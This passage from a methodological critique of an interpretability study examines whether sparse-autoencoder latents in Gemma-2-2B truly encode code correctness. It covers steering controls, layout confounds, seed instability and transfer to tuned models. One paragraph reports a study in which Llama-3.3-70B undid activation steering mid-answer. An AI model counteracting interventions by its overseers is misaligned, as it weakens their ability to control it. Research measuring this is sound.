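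The second was the control latent, the more useful comparison. The paper doesn't state how many programs the control repaired at a strength of 29, but its choice of test matters here too. Suppose the control had repaired 3. A binomial test that treats 3 in 272 as the exact background rate gives 11 repairs a p-value of about 0.0003. Comparing the two interventions program by program accounts for the uncertainty in the control's count, and gives a p-value between 0.004 and 0.03, depending on how many programs both repaired.

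A latent from layer 1 is also a poor match for one from layer 16. The length of the residual stream changes with depth, so a vector of length 29 may be a much larger or smaller disturbance in layer 1, and its effect has 15 more layers to fade or grow. A latent can also fail to distinguish passing from failing programs simply because it is inactive on all of them. Removing a direction that the model hardly uses for code would probably have little effect, so finding a larger effect from another latent would be weak evidence for its explanation.

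Tahimic and Cheng chose the strength of 29 by searching on the calibration problems. They first tried strengths at intervals of 10, then narrowed the range with a golden section search, which compares two points inside an interval and discards the end next to the worse one. This method assumes that the repair rate has a single peak. The calibration set has about 97 problems, of which around 68 failed. At a repair rate of 4%, a strength repaired about three programs, so one lucky repair could decide which strength the search chose.

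The search for L16-11225 also maximized repairs without counting broken programs. A search for the highest pass rate might have chosen weaker steering, or none. For L25-2853, the search maximized the average of the corruption rate and the similarity between the old and new code. A program that is intact except for a few stray eights scores well on both, so the search favored inserting small amounts of junk over introducing subtle logic errors.

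The control used the strengths chosen for the other two latents, but it should have had its own search for a suitable strength. The choice of strength affected the results in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), which steered Llama-3.3-70B toward irrelevant topics and counted how often the model restarted its answer. It did so in 7.4% of responses when each latent had its own strength, but in at most 2.7% with any single strength shared by all latents, because a shared strength had little effect for some latents and produced gibberish for others.

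Some researchers scale steering strengths to make them easier to compare. *CorrSteer* (2025) sets each latent's strength from its average activation, which keeps the push close to the latent's normal range. *COMPASS* (2026) steers attention heads and measures each push in standard deviations of the head's activations along the chosen direction. If the stream at layer 16 had a standard deviation of 2 along L16-11225, a push of 29 would be 14.5 standard deviations, and success at that strength would be weak evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use.

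A better control group for L16-11225 would be perhaps 99 other latents from layer 16 that are active at the end of the prompt about as often and as strongly as L16-11225. Unlike L16-11225, they should be active as often and as strongly before failing programs as before passing ones. The researcher would add each latent's vector to the same tokens at the same strength, then repeat the comparison with a separate strength search for each latent. If L16-11225 raised the pass rate more than all 99 controls, the p-value would be 0.01.

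For orthogonalization, the control edits also need to remove as much from the residual stream as the latent's edit does. This amount can be measured as the average size of the stream's component along the removed direction, over all layers and tokens. It can differ greatly between two decoder directions of length one, and removing the larger component will usually do more damage.

### L16-11225 as a latent for layout

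Tahimic and Cheng report that removing L16-11225's direction degraded functional code into empty strings or comments that were still relevant to the task. They conclude that the model represents the task but needs this "correct-steering" latent to produce executable code.

This observation would fit at least as well if the latent governed the layout of Python programs, including when to end a comment, start a new line and indent. The prompt ends with the comment `# Solution:`, so the model must first stop writing comments. If it can't, every program fails, regardless of what the model has computed about the algorithm. An edit that only prevented Gemma-2-2B from writing line breaks would have a similar corruption rate, but it would not show that line breaks represent correctness.

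The layout hypothesis also explains why L16-11225 promotes spaces, tabs and comments. It could explain the latent's separation score too. A base model may sometimes continue a prompt like this with more prose or another exercise, and such outputs rarely pass. A latent for "code starts here" would then be active more often before programs that pass, even if it carried no information about their logic.

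The repair of `char_frequency` is the main evidence against the layout hypothesis, because the original program was already valid Python. The hypothesis could still explain the repair if a push toward line breaks and indentation favors a function with several lines over a single `return`, and the longer version happens to be right. This is speculative, but if it is true, the programs that steering repaired should mostly have become longer, and those it broke should often have been correct one-liners. Steering changed the outcome of only 28 programs, so one person could check this by reading them all.

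The number of broken programs also suggests that the direction does more than the latent's selection score measures. Suppose L16-11225 was active at the last prompt token for 60% of the 116 passing programs, or about 70. Removing its direction broke 97, so at least 27 must have failed because of the latent's activity at other tokens or because other parts of the model use the same direction. Ablating only the latent, first at the last prompt token and then everywhere, would distinguish these two causes.

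### Separating layout from correctness

A program can fail a test because it contains no function, doesn't parse, crashes, or runs but returns a wrong answer, so the simplest improvement is to record these failures separately. The layout hypothesis predicts that removing L16-11225 mainly produces programs that contain no function or don't parse. If the latent concerns correctness, removing it should instead produce more programs that run but return wrong answers.

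Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, argue that researchers who steer toward secure code should also measure whether it still parses and works. An experiment by Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, illustrates why. They optimized a steering direction to make a model more likely to write the tokens of reference solutions. Steering reduced the number of tasks solved from 15 to 5 out of 30, but most of this loss seems to come from broken syntax. The number of programs that compiled fell from 26 to 9, while the share of compiled programs that passed barely changed, from 58% to 56%. These numbers are small, and the nine programs may come from easier tasks.

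The evaluation code can also create apparent repairs. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* lists five defects in its pipeline that had each changed a result before being fixed. One put unparseable text into 13.4% of the attempts at a suspected fault, and another accepted programs that had been cut off. If Tahimic and Cheng's evaluation was sensitive to where a program starts or ends, a latent for spaces and comments could change whether a program passes without changing its algorithm.

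As another test, the researcher can start the program for the model by adding the function's header and first indentation to the prompt, then remove L16-11225's direction as before. If most programs now remain intact, the earlier removal had mainly prevented the model from starting to write code. The researcher could also test whether the latent's activation depends on the comment by ending the prompt with a line break or replacing the comment with a plain sentence.

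A more precise test uses pairs of programs with the same layout and different logic. Miglani and colleagues created such pairs by making small changes that still compile, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The researcher gives the model a correct program up to the changed token and calculates

margin = log P(correct token) − log P(wrong token)

with and without the latent. Suppose the model gives `<=` a probability of 80% and `<` a probability of 16%, and that ablation lowers them to 40% and 8%. Both tokens have lost half their probability, perhaps to a line break, but the correct one is still five times as likely, so the margin hasn't changed. The latent affects layout here. If ablation makes both probabilities 40%, the margin falls from 1.6 to zero, and the latent has helped the model choose the right operator.

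Testing the latent in a language with braces, such as Java, provides a further check. A Java program still runs when its indentation is lost or irregular, so a latent that only controls indentation should matter much less than in Python. Code can still end up inside a comment, so the researcher needs to start the program for the model in Java too. Gemma-2-2B may solve fewer problems in Java, so the researcher should compare the latent with the same matched controls in both languages rather than compare raw corruption rates.

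In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) apply such matching extensively to errors in the use of cryptographic functions, such as choosing the outdated hash function SHA-1 over SHA-256. They built 48,000 pairs of secure and insecure programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. Each pair exists in four structural forms, depending on whether the critical value has its own variable and whether a helper function supplies it.

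For each pair, they subtracted the model's average internal state on the insecure program from its average on the secure one. Across five models, the resulting vectors for the same error in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for different errors in the same language. The models therefore represented the type of repair similarly across languages with quite different syntax. If a latent represents correct logic, its effect should likewise persist when the language or indentation changes.

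### Directions found without an autoencoder

A researcher who wants a direction for correctness doesn't need an autoencoder. The usual alternative is to subtract two averages of the residual stream:

v = mean(x before or during passing programs) − mean(x before or during failing programs)

This direction uses all the information in the stream, including what the autoencoder misses. However, it mixes together every difference between the groups, such as layout and difficulty.

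The most favorable results come from *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 paper on two Qwen2.5-Coder models. On MBPP+, steering along a single correctness direction raised the pass rate by up to 15.6% in the 1.5B model and 11.0% in the 7B model. Steering the opposite way lowered it by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. These figures describe the overall pass rate, so they already account for passing programs that steering broke, which makes them much stronger evidence of a useful intervention than 11 repairs and 17 breaks. However, they are the largest effects across the tested settings, and effects selected this way tend to be smaller on new problems.

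Steering alone can't establish the paper's conclusion that correctness lies along a single axis, because other directions may have the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that all produce similar code-writing behavior in one model, so directions that make a model write code are apparently easy to find.

Miglani and colleagues got a less encouraging result with diffusion models, which write a program by revising a partly masked text over several steps. They fitted a correctness direction to the average state over the program's tokens, and compared passing and failing attempts at the same problem to control for task difficulty. The direction distinguished them in all six models, with peak AUROCs between about 0.67 and 0.81. In DiffuCoder-7B, it also distinguished programs that differed only by a small edit,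 with an AUROC of 0.67 on MBPP+, so it didn't depend entirely on style.

Steering with the same direction didn't help:

| Intervention in DiffuCoder-7B | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Ten random directions of equal length, average | 42.9% |
| Toward "passing" | 38.8% |
| Toward "failing" | 29.8% |

The push toward "passing" shows why the last row doesn't prove that the direction controls correctness. Disturbing a direction that matters to the model can easily break programs, even if the direction contains no information about how to repair them. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict is too coarse to guide repairs, because one program needs a different boundary condition and another needs a different algorithm. The random directions had almost no effect. If random latents in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B behaved the same way, L16-11225's 11 repairs would be harder to explain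 as the result of a general disturbance.

Directions for factual correctness have passed a similar control. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points on questions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one. The largest steering vectors were only a quarter as long as the average activation. This result may not carry over to program repair, which can require dozens of new tokens, whereas answering a question often means choosing between a few known answers.

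This difference may also explain why steering toward secure code works comparatively well. A program that uses SHA-1 needs one substitution, and the same one repairs many other programs. Lu and colleagues combined their repair vectors into one direction per model, which raised the share of programs that were secure in the intended respect by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. The direction still helped with types of error they had left out of it.

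Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, looked for the parts of a model that make its code secure. They collected 9,342 pairs of secure and vulnerable Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, covering five types of vulnerability. They then ranked attention heads twice, first by how well a probe on the head's output could distinguish secure from vulnerable programs, and then by how much the model's preference for the secure program changed when they set the head's output to zero.

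The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations no stronger than 0.072. For each type of vulnerability, the head with the largest causal effect ranked between 65th and 250th in the probe ranking. Yan and Yao tested only the 256 highest-ranking heads for causal effects, which may weaken the correlation. Still, steering the heads from the causal ranking reduced vulnerabilities by 14.6% more than steering those from the probe ranking. The separation score is also a measure of prediction, so it is a doubtful way to choose latents for steering. Tahimic and Cheng could have ablated their top few hundred candidates on the calibration problems and chosen from those that affected the programs.

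Yan and Yao also found that steering toward security made programs less likely to work. To counter this, they added a separate correctness direction, obtained by comparing working and faulty programs that were all secure. Comparing programs with identical layout would control for layout in the same way. With both directions, the vulnerability rate fell by an average of 26.9% and functional correctness rose by 7.5%. In the main evaluation, GPT-4.1 judged whether programs worked, so these correctness figures aren't directly comparable with pass rates on MBPP. Unit tests were available for three of the five types.

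### Latents that are hard to steer and models that resist

When steering with a latent has little effect, its label may be wrong, or the latent may need a higher steering strength than others. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how much the required strength varies. For latents related to refusal, they looked for the lowest strength at which each one raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 latents reached this threshold, at a median strength of 3. In layer 22, 27% didn't reach it even at a strength of 20. In layer 24, steering made so much of the output incoherent that they excluded the layer from their main analysis.

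Refusing a request is easier than repairing a program, so these strengths don't tell us how much steering L16-11225 should need. However, the results for layer 24 suggest that L25-2853, one layer later, was an unpromising choice regardless of its label.

Khan and colleagues could partly predict the required strength from the autoencoder's weights. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbors tended to need weaker steering. The required strength correlated with the average similarity to the 50 nearest neighbors at −0.29 in layer 20 and −0.51 in layer 22. Their explanation is that steering along one direction also moves the stream along similar ones. If a neighbor has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to L16-11225, a push of 29 along L16-11225 moves the stream by 11.6 along the neighbor's direction.

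This makes some latents convenient for steering but weakens the conclusion that a particular latent caused the effect, because a cluster of similar latents may have produced it together. A researcher can check by steering with each of the latent's nearest neighbors at the same strength. If several of them repair the same 11 programs, the explanation should refer to the cluster.

Models can also counteract steering while they write. McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it toward body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, although the steering continued. It recovered in this way in 3.8% of responses. Setting 26 latents linked to self-correction to zero lowered this to 2.8%, while ablating random latents did not reduce how often the model started again.

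When McKenzie and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B at layer 16, the rate of explicit recovery was below 1%, so explicit recovery is unlikely to explain the weak effect of L16-11225. However, they counted only restarts that the model put into words, and later layers could cancel part of the added vector without this showing in the text. A researcher could detect this by measuring the residual stream's component along the decoder direction after each later layer, with and without steering.

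The following table pairs claims about a latent in a code model with the tests they require.

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the latent improves programs | Change in the overall pass rate, compared with matched latents and with a second attempt | Matched latents or a second attempt do as well |
| The model uses the latent in normal operation | Ablation at the latent's actual activation | No more change than from ablating matched latents, even when other heads can't compensate |
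| The model needs the latent's direction | Orthogonalization, compared with directions that carry an equally large part of the stream | Removing those directions does as much damage |
| The latent concerns logic and not layout | Margins between correct and wrong tokens in programs with the same layout | Only the probabilities of whitespace and comments change |
| Removing the latent damages the algorithm | Separate counts of programs that are missing, don't parse, crash or return wrong answers, after a supplied header | Programs survive once the model has a header |
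| The latent represents correctness in general | The same interventions in a language with braces | The effect appears only in Python |
| This latent in particular causes the effect | Steering with its nearest neighbors and with perpendicular directions | Several of them change the same programs |
| The latent has no effect | A range of strengths, with measurements of the added vector in later layers | Stronger pushes work, or later layers cancel the vector |

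## How much the explanation depends on the autoencoder and the model

The interventions in the previous section do not test how the latent depends on the autoencoder's training. L16-11225 comes from an autoencoder that Google trained on layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B with a particular size, sparsity penalty, collection of texts and set of random starting weights. Other choices might have produced different latents, giving Tahimic and Cheng a different list of candidates to search.

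Some findings about the model would hold even if another autoencoder didn't contain the same direction. For example, removing L16-11225's direction in Gemma-2-2B broke 97 of 116 passing programs. The choice of autoencoder matters more when a researcher treats the direction as a unit, for instance by reading its top tokens as one function or by naming it as the reason a head attends to the tests.

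### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. The two processed the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

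Two runs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

Many unshared latents had convincing descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict where the latent was active. Yet its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. So a convincing description is weak evidence that a second run would find the same latent.

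Earlier work had found more consistency across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports similar results from two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose mention studies of GPT-2 in which over 90% of latents were shared. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier autoencoders being smaller and partly to their use of ReLU, which sets only negative inputs to zero. Paulo and Belrose's own autoencoders used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations.

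Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream to estimate how often each latent reappears across runs. They counted a latent as present in another run if its decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to one in that run. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, which was measured on another model with twice as many latents and a stricter matching rule that also includes the encoder.

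They also compared designs. Here, a latent is "stable" if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Design (average active latents) | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (62) | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU (58) | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK (64) | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so these results make it more likely than not that a second training run would produce a latent close to L16-11225. But the results come from GPT-2, and Tahimic and Cheng picked their latents for extreme scores among hundreds of thousands, so the average may not apply to those latents.

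Directions that match at 0.7 can also still differ. If d is the original direction, its counterpart is 0.7d plus 0.71 times a perpendicular direction r, so the new part is about as long as the shared one. For example, the top token of L19-5441 is a spelling of "none" with a score of 1.35. The shared part would give it 0.95 in the counterpart's vocabulary projection. A token that scores 1.5 along r would get 1.07 from the new part alone and could outrank it.

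The main reply to the seed problem is that stable latents matter more to the model's predictions than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random stable latents from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. Removing the stable ones damaged the predictions much more. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

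Even the unstable latents, taken together, occupied similar subspaces in every run. A subspace can have many sets of axes, and each run may produce a different one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. If L16-11225 is unstable, its token list describes one arbitrary axis, but the subspace around it could still be real.

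Researchers can't use Gemma Scope alone to determine how much an explanation depends on the autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them isn't independent evidence.

### Larger autoencoders

Gemma Scope offers autoencoders in several sizes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared sizes by adding latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added information the smaller autoencoder lacked, whereas a worse reconstruction means the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and now counts it twice.

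Of 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half the size, while the other 879 did. One of the unmatched latents was active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. If Gemma-2-2B has a more specific direction for program correctness, the 16,384 latents that Tahimic and Cheng searched in each layer may not include it.

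Larger autoencoders also represent the same concepts differently from smaller ones. A small autoencoder might have three latents for colors and three for shapes, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination of color and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favors the second arrangement even if the model itself represents color and shape separately.

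Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. It rebuilt each direction from about four simpler ones on average. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, separated into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The simpler directions explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many latents are at least partly combinations.

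If a latent combines several features, its token list and pair scores mix the effects of those features. For example, L16-11225 promotes spaces, tabs and comments, and a wider autoencoder might have separate latents for indentation and for comments. Removing each one separately would directly test the layout hypothesis, since it could show whether programs fail because the model can't indent or because it can't end a comment.

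### Latents that are silent where they should be active

*Absorption* is harder to notice than a split into two clean latents, because the general latent remains but stops responding to some of its cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports this in Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope autoencoders.

Latent 6510 in one of the layer-3 autoencoders is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 is active on variants of that word. Its decoder direction has a similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latent 1085, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. After they removed the "starts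 with S" component from its decoder direction, ablating it had little effect.

Training produces this arrangement because of the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with S, so separate latents for the word and the letter would both be active whenever it appears. One latent that writes both directions gives the same reconstruction at half the penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Moving to a wider Gemma Scope autoencoder could therefore split L16-11225 usefully but also create new gaps.

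In code, a latent for `print(` might absorb the latent for unclosed brackets. The bracket latent would then be inactive inside `print(`, and ablating it there would have no effect. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model closes these brackets by another mechanism. A clue in the weights is that the `print(` latent's decoder direction includes the bracket latent's, while the bracket latent's encoder direction points away from `print(`.

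Chanin and colleagues couldn't measure absorption after layer 17. By then, attention had moved information about the first letter away from the word, so ablating latents at the word hardly changed the answer. This limit comes from their spelling task. A similar test could still work for L19-5441, which Tahimic and Cheng read at the end of the prompt, if the researcher had a probe for the property the latent supposedly detects.

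### Several latents with one direction

Two latents can also write similar directions in response to different inputs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls this *feature sharding*. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, latent 41902 is active on "the", and latent 46571 is active on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either decoder direction where both latents were inactive raised the logit of the token "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61).

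Two latents can have similar decoder directions, and so similar vocabulary projections, but activate on different inputs. Ablating one doesn't stop the other from writing the same direction elsewhere, while orthogonalization removes that direction from both. This might be why removing L16-11225's direction broke more programs than the latent's activity at the last prompt token seems to explain. A researcher could check by listing the other layer-16 latents with similar decoder directions and recording where in a program they activate.

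Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders to see whether such problems affect the latents that matter most. They ranked latents by *dominance*, a latent's average share of total activation. In the median autoencoder, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent, at a similarity threshold of 0.7.

Zhang and Wang also tested whether dominant latents have a single meaning. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activated it. The ranking was exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% by chance. They interpret the lower score for dominant latents as hidden polysemanticity, meaning that these latents combine unrelated meanings more often than standard evaluations suggest.

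The gap is statistically clear but small, and it wasn't significant for JumpReLU autoencoders, the kind in Gemma Scope. Zhang and Wang suspect that their JumpReLU autoencoders had too many active latents to show the gap, since JumpReLU had the largest gap in their simulations. For now, their results are a good reason to look for duplicates of L16-11225, but only weak evidence that its meaning is mixed.

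### Models that have learned nothing

If a method finds equally convincing latents in an untrained model, those latents can't be evidence of what training produced. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, trained new autoencoders on the resulting states, and had a language model describe 100 latents from each.

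In many settings, descriptions of latents from a random network scored about as well as those for the trained model, especially in the larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, scores fell to about chance. A random network still gives repeated words related internal states, so an autoencoder can find latents for particular words even though the network has learned nothing about them.

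One measure did separate trained from randomized models, as latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models but still responded to only one or a few in randomized ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply when GPT-2 had random weights, although the latents' descriptions could still score well.

A readable token list isn't reliable evidence of training. In a randomized Gemma 2 that kept its shared embedding and unembedding matrix, a latent that only recognized `None` could still have `None` at the top of its vocabulary projection.

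The same control would be useful for the predicting latents. A researcher could run the MBPP prompts through a randomized Gemma-2-2B, train an autoencoder on its states, and select latents using the trained model's passes and failures as labels. If the best of these latents also reached an AUROC of 0.6 on held-out problems, the original result could be explained without an internal judgment of correctness.

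### What the reconstruction error can hide

An autoencoder can have a high average reconstruction score and still perform poorly on code. Leask and colleagues list a loss recovery of 98.3% for a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents, so replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the model's prediction loss 1.7% as much as replacing it with zeros does. If a tenth of the text were code, and replacing the stream with zeros raised the loss equally on code and prose, a recovery of 99.3% on prose and 89.3% on code would still average 98.3%.

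The error may also contain whole features. On texts where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller GPT-2 autoencoder's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice as much as the larger one's. A researcher looking only at the smaller autoencoder's list of latents would not have known that this feature was missing.

Training on general text makes the autoencoder more likely to omit rare distinctions in code. A latent that lowers the squared error by 10 on one token in 100,000 reduces the average error per token by 0.0001. A latent that lowers it by 0.1 on one token in a hundred reduces the average by 0.001, ten times as much. With a limited number of latents, training will favor the second, even if the first distinguishes `<` from `<=` in a loop condition.

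A researcher can test the autoencoder by replacing the residual stream at layer 16 with its reconstruction while Gemma-2-2B writes programs. If the pass rate drops well below 29.9%, the latents are missing something the model uses to write correct programs. The researcher can also train two probes to predict whether a program will pass, one on the original stream and the other on the reconstruction error alone. If the probe on the error predicts success nearly as well, a search over latents will miss much of the relevant information. Training an autoencoder on Python would show whether code-specific data recovers that information.

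### Transfer to the instruction-tuned model

Gemma Scope's autoencoders for these layers were trained on the base model. Tahimic and Cheng applied the same latents to the instruction-tuned version and concluded that the mechanisms for code correctness persist. Their evidence is an F1 of 0.772 for the "error" latent and a correction rate of 2.93% for steering.

The instruction-tuned model passed 38.4% of the problems, so labeling every program wrong gives an F1 of 0.762. The latent's F1 is 0.01 higher, the same gain as from flagging all 239 failing programs and all but 8 of the 149 that passed. Tahimic and Cheng also note that F1 stays above 0.75, their threshold for reliability, but labeling every program wrong meets that threshold in both models. An AUROC for the instruction-tuned model would be more informative than F1.

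The seven repairs from steering could come from a general disturbance, as in the base model, and are too few to show whether the effect weakened. Tahimic and Cheng report no corruption rate for the instruction-tuned model and didn't repeat the orthogonalization on it, although that method gave the strongest result in the base model.

Even a strong effect could reflect something less specific than a correctness mechanism, because instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights. Many directions probably keep their roles, including those for indentation and comments. Showing that a mechanism persists requires evidence that the latent affects the same heads and the same choices between tokens in both the base and instruction-tuned models, and does so more than matched control latents.

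For the predicting latents, the most informative problems are those that only one of the two models solved. The instruction-tuned model solved 33 more test problems than the base model, so it alone solved at least 33. If L19-5441 tracks whether the current model will fail, its activation on these problems should decrease after tuning, and by more than on problems that both models fail. If it tracks the difficulty or format of the prompt, its activation should change by the same amount on both sets of problems.

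### Newer collections and a procedure for replication

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, provides TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, which range from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. The autoencoders have between about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. Researchers can isolate the effect of sparsity only in the five dense models, where the autoencoders at both sparsity levels are the same size. In the two mixture-of-experts models, the autoencoders with 100 active latents are also four times as large as those with 50.

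Six of the seven sets of autoencoders come from base models. The seventh, for Qwen3.5-27B, comes from the instruction-tuned version and avoids the transfer problem. The release lists no repeats with different seeds, though repeats would be especially useful for TopK. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5.3% to 11.8%.

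Gemma Scope 2 is Google's corresponding collection for the newer Gemma 3 models. Because it covers a different model family, researchers can't use it to check whether L16-11225 would reappear in Gemma-2-2B, but they can use it to repeat the whole search on related models.

For a replication within Gemma-2-2B, the best comparison is a new autoencoder for layer 16 with a different seed and otherwise the same settings. The wider Gemma Scope autoencoders require no training but test size more than seed. The researcher can then proceed as follows:

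1. Find the new decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to the old one. Among 16,384 random directions in this space, the best would reach only about 0.08, so 0.4 is already far from chance. For the results to count as the same latent, 0.7 is a more sensible minimum.
2. Run both autoencoders on the same programs and general texts, and correlate the two latents' activations token by token. A similar decoder direction with different activations suggests sharding. If the new latent is silent on one specific group of cases, another latent may have absorbed them.
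3. If there is no good match, measure how much of the old direction lies in the span of its ten nearest neighbors in the new autoencoder. Ten neighbors chosen from random directions would capture about 5% of its squared length. A much higher share suggests that the new autoencoder has divided the same subspace differently.
4. Repeat the selection on the original problems without using the match, and see where the matching latent ranks. If it ranks far down, the original choice depended on the autoencoder.
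5. Repeat the token, attention and intervention tests with the new latent, or with the whole span if several latents share the old role. Each intervention needs new control latents from the same autoencoder.

The first and third steps don't work between different models, because the entries of one model's residual stream have no fixed relation to those of another. The researcher has to match latents by their activations on the same programs, comparing them by character or by line because tokenizers differ. A latent in Qwen3.5-9B that is active in the same places as L16-11225 would still need its own interventions, because the two models could use the same information in different ways.
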